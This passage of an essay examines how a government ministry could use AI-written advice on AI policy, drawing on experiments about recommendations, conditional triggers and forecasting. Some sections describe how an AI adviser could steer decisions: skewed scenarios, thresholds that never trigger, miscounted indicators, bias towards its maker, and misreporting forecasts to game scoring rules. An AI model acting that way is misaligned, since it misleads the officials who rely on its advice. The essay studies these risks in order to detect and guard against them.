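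Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which would work like Prudence. It may rule out unlikely options, but it doesn't have to recommend a choice. He intends it for important, rare decisions, when an accountable person has time to explore. The ministry's choice fits that description well. He admits that it will probably take more effort to use than a recommendation, and that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too.

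Conditional advice names an action for each future, which evaluative AI does not. But both give the decision-maker more than one possibility to consider, so tests of one are some guide to the other. One study that Miller cites, of trainee anaesthetists, suggests that considering several possibilities isn't enough. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who did best quickly settled on an answer and then looked for evidence against it.

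*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports the first controlled test of the proposal, in which 302 people judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against each price.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
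|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

People who saw evidence on every price made slightly better forecasts and took no longer. However, Le and colleagues had chosen the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favours any format that makes people rely on it less. Compared with the prediction, the full evidence prevented 20.6 mistakes per hundred houses when the AI was wrong and added 6.6 when it was right. If the AI is right a share *a* of the time, and people treat a better AI the same way, the two formats produce equally many mistakes when

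20.6 × (1 − *a*) = 6.6 × *a*, which gives *a* ≈ 0.76.

If the AI were more accurate, the plain prediction would work better. The true break-even point is probably a little lower, because some people who reject a wrong price choose another wrong one. For house prices, someone could measure the AI's accuracy and pick the format accordingly, but nobody knows how often an adviser on AI strategy is right.

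The full evidence could also mislead people. For one house, it pointed strongly to a medium price when the true price was high, and everyone who saw it chose medium. Even without a recommendation, the AI still influences people because they depend on the evidence it selects.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested the idea again with 290 people, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. The AI's help was right 70 percent of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate overall than people who received one, and they took longer (48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9).

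The difference was in how much evidence people wanted before saying the theme was there. Those with a recommendation needed less than people working without AI, even when they could also explore other interpretations. Those who had only the evidence kept roughly the same standard as people without AI. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but it may not have been harmful, because people without AI were already reluctant to answer yes. A lower standard means more false alarms and fewer misses, and which is worse depends on the decision. But the minister would want to know that her standard had moved, and she could not learn that from the number of correct decisions.

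Giving reasons with advice is also a weaker safeguard than the example of the two ministers might suggest. In *AI Knows Best?*, a 2025 study of tutoring decisions, people who saw a wrong AI suggestion made more mistakes than people who saw no suggestion, whether it was only a label or included written reasoning. A minister who is given reasons can use them to spot a flaw in the plan, but bad reasons may also persuade her.

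### When a single recommendation did better

Two experiments with medical staff give less support to presenting evidence and options. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers a limited time to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Compared with no help, a summary of the patient's information did not significantly improve their decisions, but a summary with a recommendation did, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The difference between the summary alone and the summary with a recommendation could have been due to chance.

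The recommendation appeared only after the patient description, when many participants had already made up their minds. Some reconsidered when it differed from their decision. One emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even if it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think".

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing one branch with several. The researchers gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each physician received one kind of AI advice and also decided one case without any. Five specialists had already rated every possible treatment.

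| Advice | Chose a best-rated treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The AI's advice on these cases was poor, yet physicians with a single recommendation did best. They often chose a treatment one step away from the recommended one, for example by accepting the amount of fluid but changing the drugs. When the advice was poor, these adjusted treatments were usually much better than more distant ones. These physicians also adopted some recommendations unchanged, about as readily when the advice was bad as when it was good. Physicians with several options tended to pick one from the list. Some found the list unpleasant, and one wrote that "it is frustrating to get opposing recommendations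 with similar confidence".

Only the difference between the recommended treatment and the options to avoid was statistically significant. The most relevant comparison, 56.3 against 47.9 percent, could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Still, the result goes against the expectation that more options make people think harder. A single recommendation can contradict a physician's own view and give her a reason to think again, while a list of options is more likely to include what she already wanted to do.

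The evidence on learning, however, favors withholding the recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on nutrition choices in which people learned from AI explanations shown without a recommendation, but learned nothing if a recommendation followed their own answer. In the word puzzles, the people who had only evidence improved most at telling real themes from false ones. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tests a compromise, an algorithm that gives advice only when it is likely to help. In the experiment, this improved decisions more than constant advice did and also had advantages for learning. Strategic understanding is closer to learning than to getting today's case right, so these results give some support to withholding the answer. But the tasks were simple and gave people repeated practice, whereas a minister may decide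 on a licensing regime only once.

No published experiment appears to have compared conditional advice with a single-point recommendation from an AI system. The sepsis study came close by accident. Its physicians could choose a few conditional treatments, such as giving some fluid, then starting a drug to raise blood pressure if the patient did not respond. The AI could rank only unconditional treatments, so it never recommended such a plan. It also listed its options without naming any observation that would make one right and the others wrong. Conditional advice names such observations, which might have spared the physicians some frustration or only given them more to read. Existing results don't settle which, since *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the best form of AI support depends on the task.

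### Why an adviser might still give one answer

Speed is a good reason for advisers to tell the minister what to do in an emergency, such as when she has an hour to decide whether to cut off a deployed model. It is a weak reason when she is deciding on a regime that takes a year to build. In the experiments, giving people evidence or options also did not always slow them down.

A single recommendation also makes it clear who was responsible. If the advisers wrote "do not build" and progress turned out to be rapid, everyone would know they had been wrong. Advisers who describe five futures can always point to the one that happened. Conditional advice avoids this problem only if its triggers are definite and the advisers are as answerable for them as they would be for a forecast. But clear responsibility can also discourage a minister from using her own judgment. Some of the medical staff worried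 that they would lose their team's trust or face legal trouble if they overrode an AI recommendation, and a minister might fear the headlines if she overruled her advisers and a disaster followed.

A minister has less attention to spare than the participants in any of these experiments, who had only the experiment to attend to. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, accepts that decision-makers may prefer simple recommendations because evaluative AI takes more effort. A plan with ten branches and a page of reasons for each could easily go unread, and the minister would then have only the dashboard. But triggers can also save attention. Like Noti and Chen's algorithm, a good signpost lets the minister ignore the subject until a reading matters. By then she may have forgotten the reasons behind the plan, so whoever sends her the reading should include them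 again.

The most serious risk of offering many branches is that the reader picks the convenient one. Suppose the minister has promised the industry no new rules, and the inspectors count 46 AI-led projects in 100, with a likely error of about ten either way. She could fairly claim that this is steady progress and decline to adopt the regime. If she wanted the regime for other reasons, she could claim that the true share had probably passed one half. If she had been given a single recommendation, she would have to reject it openly to do something else.

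Nobody seems to have tested this with lists of branches. The nearest evidence is *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment in which people received vague advice from an algorithm they could not inspect. How far they changed their minds seemed to depend partly on whether the advice confirmed what they already believed. Branches give such a reader more to choose from, especially if the advisers leave her to decide which future she is in.

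The advisers can remove most of that choice by naming the branch that applies today. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that AI systems show the most direct advice first and let people explore further if they wish. The ministry's advisers could do the same on half a page:

> We advise against building the licensing regime this quarter. The inspectors' count is 31. We would start building at 50, because rapid progress would then be about as likely as not and the regime takes a year to set up. If a large developer moves its research abroad, we would like you to call us before relying on the count.

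The minister can read this in less than a minute. To disagree with it, she would have to dispute the count, the level or the reason for it, and could not choose a branch because she preferred it.

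## When an AI system writes the branches and reads the indicators

Suppose an AI system wrote the half-page note advising the minister against a licensing regime. She would still make the decision, but the note depends on earlier choices about which futures to consider, what to do in each, how many projects should trigger construction and which projects to count. If the system made those choices too, the minister could only accept or reject a plan she had no part in shaping.

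It may also matter who built the system. If the ministry buys it from the largest developer, the advice could favour that developer, which would itself need a licence. Training could produce this bias even if no one planned it and the system had no such intention.

### Four places where judgment can pass to the adviser

The system might write three scenarios that differ in the speed of progress, but in all of them licensing drives the developers abroad. Each could be plausible by itself. The minister would conclude that licensing is always a mistake, because she never read about a future in which the developers stayed.

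To check the choice of scenarios, the ministry can fix the axes itself and have a second party write another set of scenarios before seeing the first. It should then ask why any scenario appears in only one set. A second language model may not be independent enough of the first to serve as the second party. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' forecasts for the same football matches had an average correlation of 0.943. Some of this agreement is harmless, since good forecasters all recognise a favourite, but averaging the seven forecasts improved on the average model's Brier score by only 0.0047, which suggests that the models also made many of the same mistakes.

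The minister can also cede judgment to the system when it assigns actions to scenarios. For a scenario of rapid progress, it might offer her two options, requiring a permit to release a model or requiring no permit. She would make the final choice, but neither option would cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. Her staff can test for such gaps by filling in an action for each scenario themselves before they see the system's version.

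Mengesha and colleagues suggest another safeguard for judging the actions. One person argues in words how well an action would work, and someone else turns the argument into a score. This makes it easier to tell whether people disagree about the action or are using the scale differently. Mengesha and colleagues think a language model could do the scoring while people make the arguments.

Thresholds are easier to manipulate because a bad one can look prudent. The system might propose this:

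> Start building the regime when AI leads at least half of the research at all three developers for four consecutive quarters, according to the developers' own reports.

Requiring all three developers guards against one odd result, and requiring four quarters guards against a temporary rise. But the trigger then needs 12 readings above one half. If each reading independently had a 90 percent chance of passing, all 12 would pass only 28 percent of the time (0.9 to the twelfth power). Even if they all passed, the fourth quarter's readings would come nine months after the first, and the ministry would need another year to build the regime. Any developer could also prevent the trigger from going off by putting a person nominally in charge of enough projects.

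The ministry can test the trigger on data from past years to see whether it would have gone off in time. At Anthropic in 2026, the pace of progress nearly doubled while people probably still led most projects, so neither this trigger nor the ministry's original one would have gone off.

However, a system that knows what happened can choose triggers that would have worked in the past. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, warns that models cannot pretend not to know things, citing a study that found a 52 percent gap in Brier scores when researchers asked them to. A fair test of a system's choice of triggers would need a model whose training data ended before the events. The ministry can also test a trigger on the system's own story of rapid progress by working out what the inspectors would count in each quarter. If the trigger goes off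 after the disaster in that story, or never, it is useless in the future it was meant for.

Finally, the system may read the indicators. Suppose AI leads 55 of the 100 projects in a sample, but the system classifies ten of those as led by people because a manager approved them. The count is then 45, and the ministry doesn't build. Inspectors can reread 20 of the projects at random without seeing the system's verdicts. With ten mistakes in the sample, they have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If they do, they should recount all 100, since even a few mistakes could decide the result when the share is close to one half.

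### What the ministry can grade

The ministry can check a forecast of an indicator once the actual figure is known. For example, if the system gives a 70 percent chance that the inspectors will count more than 40 AI-led projects next quarter, the ministry can grade that forecast within three months. One such forecast per quarter for each of three developers makes 12 a year, which is enough to expose a very bad forecaster fairly soon.

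Nobody can grade advice for a scenario that never happens. If progress turns out to be steady, the ministry won't learn whether its plan for rapid progress was any good. It also sees only the result of the action it takes. With three scenarios and two possible actions, the ministry will observe only one of six outcomes.

If an AI system has forecast the indicators well, that is some evidence that the rest of its advice is sound, because both depend on understanding AI research. But the system could forecast every indicator accurately and still set the trigger too high. The ministry should keep separate records of how accurate the system's forecasts are and how well its triggers and actions have worked.

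Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how AI progress would change under a different policy. They point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still doesn't know whether her actions would change that chance. This is a good reason to ask conditional questions, but the answers are among the hardest forecasts to grade.

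Even an honest answer can mislead if the question is poorly framed. Suppose that under rapid progress, the chance of avoiding a serious AI accident is 0.5 with licensing and 0.3 without it, while under slower progress it is 0.9 either way. If everyone expects the minister to license only under rapid progress, an honest forecaster will give 0.5 if she licenses and 0.9 if she doesn't. Licensing looks harmful because the forecaster treats her decision as evidence of how fast AI is progressing. She should instead ask what would happen under each choice if she decided today, on the evidence she already has.

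### Why an adviser can misreport without being marked wrong

Suppose the adviser privately puts the chance of avoiding a serious accident at 0.8 with licensing and 0.6 without. The minister always takes the option with the better forecast. An adviser who dislikes licensing can report 0.1 instead of 0.8 and leave the other forecast at 0.6. The minister then doesn't license, so she can grade only the 0.6, which was the adviser's real estimate. She can't check the 0.1 because she never finds out what would have happened with licensing.

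An adviser may gain from misreporting even without preferring either option. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example that Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats. One action leads to a good outcome half the time, and another a quarter of the time. The adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. For an honest adviser, who gets the first action chosen, the expected score is

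0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.69.

If the adviser reports only 0.2 for the first action, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score rises to

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The adviser scores better when the decision-maker takes the worse action, because its result is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast from a single adviser, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both honest forecasts and the best choice.

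Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, found a similar problem when several experts forecast in turn and each earns a score for improving on the previous forecast. In their example, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is 1/3. If she reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she did not improve the wind forecast. If she reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which she thinks is the worse investment, and she expects to gain 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

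Chen and colleagues then found that to make honest forecasting the best policy, the decision-maker must give every action some chance of being chosen, with rare exceptions when there is only one expert. If two experts disagree only about an action that the minister will certainly not take, nothing she observes can distinguish them. The same report therefore gives both the best expected score, although it can't be honest for both.

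The decision-maker must also divide each score by the probability of the action she took. Suppose the minister takes the option with the better forecast 95 percent of the time and the other option 5 percent of the time. When she takes the unlikely option, the adviser's score is multiplied by 20. On the two-outcome Brier scale, reporting 0.1 instead of an honest 0.8 adds 0.98 to the expected error if she takes that option. Multiplying this by the 5 percent chance and the weight of 20 still gives 0.98, so the adviser can no longer reduce the expected penalty for a false forecast by making the minister unlikely to take that option.

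Chen and colleagues compare her with a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question he never marks. If he might mark any question, and gives more weight to those he marks rarely, they have reason to work on them all.

The minister can make the chance of the worse option as low as she likes, so the lottery may add little expected loss. But she has to carry out that option if it is drawn. If she thought rapid progress 90 percent likely, not building the licensing regime would have an expected loss of 36, compared with 10 for building it. She could hardly tell parliament that she had left the country unprotected because of a lottery. If the adviser expected her to ignore the draw, the incentive to be honest would disappear.

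The ministry would also learn slowly from random choice when decisions are rare. If it made one major decision a year, with a 1 percent chance of taking the worse option, it would test that option about once a century. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities they assign to each action, and that training an AI system with very small probabilities would take enormous amounts of data. The ministry can accept the risk of random choice in small, frequent decisions, such as which developer to inspect first. These decisions would provide some evidence of honesty, though an adviser might behave differently when licensing is at stake.

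This theory assumes that the adviser cares only about the score, so it doesn't solve the problem of a system that favours its maker unless the score matters more than that preference. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating an expert who has a stake in the decision. But as Chen and colleagues note, the expert in that model forecasts an event that does not depend on the decision, so the model doesn't cover the effects of licensing.

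Language models receive no payment, but they could still come to misreport in this way. Hudson describes several ways this could happen. A model might search for the answer with the best expected score, or learn from historical data and then generalise badly when its forecasts can affect events. Competition could also select for manipulation without anyone intending it. If the ministry renews its contract with whichever system has the best record, it may favour one that steers ministers towards predictable outcomes.

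### Ways to avoid the lottery

Hudson proposes having two or more advisers compete. Each adviser's score is its accuracy minus the others' average accuracy, and the minister takes the action with the most favourable forecast from any of them. If one adviser reports 0.1 for licensing and another reports 0.8, she licenses and the first adviser loses points to the second. An adviser no longer gains by steering her towards a more predictable action, because that raises both advisers' accuracy equally.

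Hudson proves that this leads to the best action without random choice, and experiments in a toy environment support the idea. But the main proof assumes that every adviser knows the true probabilities. When they don't, a rule of acting on the most favourable forecast can lead the minister to trust the most overoptimistic adviser. The rule also gives advisers only a weak reason to be honest about actions she doesn't take. Two similar language models might make the same mistake, and then neither would gain by correcting the other.

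The ministry could instead grade advisers on something it will observe whatever it decides. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes having experts forecast observable proxies for the consequences of each action. If a neighbouring country already licenses AI models, an adviser could forecast the number of serious accidents there. The minister's choice would barely affect the adviser's score. But the neighbour may have different developers or weaker inspectors, so someone still has to judge how far its experience applies to the ministry's own plan.

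Chen and colleagues' other solution is to ask one expert for a recommendation rather than for forecasts. They show that for many kinds of preferences, including wanting the highest expected value, a decision-maker can reward the expert so that the expert does best by recommending the decision-maker's preferred action. The decision-maker doesn't need to choose at random, which is an advantage over conditional forecasts. But the minister would have to specify beforehand how much she values each result, such as a year's delay in useful products compared with one serious accident. She would also lose the probabilities, which she needs to judge when the recommendation should change.

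### Language models as forecasters

Good incentives are of little use if the system can't forecast. The broadest evidence on AI forecasting ability comes from ForecastBench, where the Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where AI systems had previously lagged.

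The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, adds in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and did little updating, although discussion and updating are a large part of how they normally work. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to object, but its point about teams is fair.

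Some of the models' accuracy may also come from copying market prices. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it received with the questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 forecasters on ForecastBench. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the price they received. None did better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, not even the superforecasters' median. So failing to beat the market doesn't make AI systems worse forecasters than people. But no market puts a price on next quarter's share of AI-led research at a particular developer, so the ministry should test its system on questions without market prices.

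Metaculus's results are less favourable to AI. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, though one of the differences could have been due to chance. In May 2026, professionals still led individual bots on the Metaculus leaderboard. These results and ForecastBench's are not directly comparable because they use different questions and different human forecasters. Together they suggest that the best systems are already useful for short-term indicator forecasts and may be close to the best people. They are much weaker evidence that AI can forecast the effects of a policy no government has tried.

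### Whether conditional forecasts fit together

The ministry can't grade most conditional forecasts quickly, but it can check immediately whether they contradict each other. For example, the advisers' earlier probabilities imply a 0.52 chance of rapid progress once AI leads half of a laboratory's research.

If a system starts from the same probabilities but answers 0.7 when the ministry asks for this one separately, at least one of its answers must be wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied this kind of check to AI forecasts, and also simpler ones, such as whether the probabilities that an event will and won't happen add up to 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) added several tests of conditional probabilities.

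*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tested models on stock-market data by looking for bets that would make a guaranteed profit at a model's own odds. Such bets exist only if the model's forecasts are inconsistent. The models differed more in consistency than in accuracy, so a ministry choosing a system should test for both. If it looked only at accuracy, it could end up with a system whose conditional forecasts contradict each other. Asking the system to reason more carefully about probability may not be enough to prevent this, since Metaculus found in two small experiments that prompts centred on Bayesian updating did worse than others.

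Consistent forecasts can still be dishonest. An adviser can report 0.1 for licensing and adjust its other answers to match. The ministry can make this harder by asking related questions in separate sessions, before the system has any sign that they bear on licensing. Suppose the system puts the chance that the ministry will license at 0.5 and the overall chance of avoiding an accident at 0.7. Honest forecasts of 0.8 with licensing and 0.6 without it fit these answers, because they average 0.7. If the system reported 0.1 instead of 0.8, the average would be 0.35, and the ministry could ask it to explain the difference.

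### Automated scenario planning

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a tool that would do much more of the work. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the sketch in February 2026 as a design for others to build. It calls the tool "scenario planning on tap", and it would work as follows:

1. The user describes a situation and a proposed action.
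2. The system fills in the details. Where a detail is uncertain, the user can choose an option, write another or have the system vary it.
3. It identifies the main actors and forces, with background research if necessary.
4. It moves forward in time. Language models make decisions for each actor, as players would in a role-playing game, and a "game master" system judges the effects.
5. It repeats the simulation hundreds of times.
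6. It looks for patterns across the runs, including points where a small change would alter the result.
7. The user receives estimates of how likely the main outcomes are and an account of what causes them, and can ask what would happen under a different action.

The ministry could enter its licensing plan and learn that a serious accident occurred in 300 of 500 runs. Chance could move that 60 percent figure by about four points either way, and more runs would reduce this error. But if the game master always has companies obey their licences, every run contains the same mistake, and more runs would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

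Forethought warns that nobody can check scenarios about 2030 until 2030, and that systematic bias in the game master would distort everything after it. Developers could test the tool on historical cases, check its consistency, or compare its output with experts' judgments, but Forethought doesn't think any of these would settle whether the tool had captured real causes or only produced coherent stories. It suggests that a track record on the parts of scenarios that do resolve could help people decide how far to trust the rest.

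The tool would also bring all four transfers of judgment into one system. It would choose many of the details that distinguish the runs, the actions governments take in them, and the turning points from which the ministry might pick its triggers. If it also read the inspectors' records to update the simulation, the ministry would have no separate reading to help it catch the tool's mistakes. Still, Forethought thinks a basic version would be valuable even without strong validation, because it could help people consider possibilities they would otherwise miss. That is reasonable if the ministry uses the runs to find gaps in its plan and does not treat the percentages as forecasts.

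People already use language models for parts of this process. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time needed to produce scenario narratives and videos by 50 percent at Fazer and 40 percent at Unum. Both companies had their own staff work on the assumptions first, then checked the models' output, Fazer by consulting outside experts and Unum by going back to the original documents. Neither company tested whether the scenarios led to better decisions than scenarios written by people.

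In OECD's *Instant Scenarios*, two staff members describe how they used seven prompts to make scenarios within minutes for their own meetings. They say that people did the analytical and strategic thinking, and they warn that the method is experimental. But in the third and fourth prompts they ask the model to list the most important changes that could disrupt the organisation's plans, and in the fifth they ask it to combine those changes into four stories. The user can correct each answer, but a busy official may accept the first list. The model would then have chosen the uncertainties, which is a large part of the thinking. The two staff members also think that scenarios people build themselves have a distinct value when the process helps them reflect. A ministry would lose that benefit if its staff saw only the finished stories.

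Models may be better at suggesting what to watch. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes a session at a 2023 forecasting conference where some participants wrote questions whose answers would help with a harder long-term question. Other participants rated these questions alongside some from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which were the model's, and on average found the model's more informative. Molly stresses that the test was very small, and current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5. The result is a reason to let an AI system propose signposts, but it offers little evidence about whether the system would set their triggers well.

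### RAND's report as an existing case

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues is already an example of AI-written advice on AI strategy. They state that GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did the primary drafting, while human researchers directed, reviewed, fact-checked and revised the work. The researchers supervised the AI systems more closely than a minister would by approving a finished note.

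The report offers scenarios, policies suited to different timelines, indicators and triggers, and researchers could have left the judgment to the models in each of these. The authorship statement doesn't show whether they did. For example, the report says that planners should reconsider their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. A researcher may have chosen that figure and told a model to explain it, or a model may have produced it and a researcher left it in. In either case, a minister who wants to use the threshold needs to know why it is one half. If a model produced it, she also needs to know whether anyone considered other thresholds, such as one third.

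The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the companies that the report's recommendations would affect. Sarma and colleagues say that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The published advice does not obviously favour the companies, since it calls for evaluation outside their laboratories and closer monitoring within them. But bias could also lead all the models to omit a recommendation, and reviewers would be unlikely to notice the omission by checking the text.

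Human reviewers also missed the report's conflicting accounts of how well models do on ARC-AGI-2. People make such mistakes without AI, so this is weak evidence against using models to draft. But it shows that reviewers can check many statements and still miss a conflict between two chapters. Such a conflict matters more when a trigger depends on one of those chapters.

RAND could test how much the drafting mattered by giving a second team the same evidence and asking it to choose triggers before reading the report. A simpler step for the ministry's own plan is for staff to record, beside each trigger, who or what proposed the number, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. If the record for "four consecutive quarters at all three developers" shows only that the AI system suggested it, the minister will have reason to question that number first.
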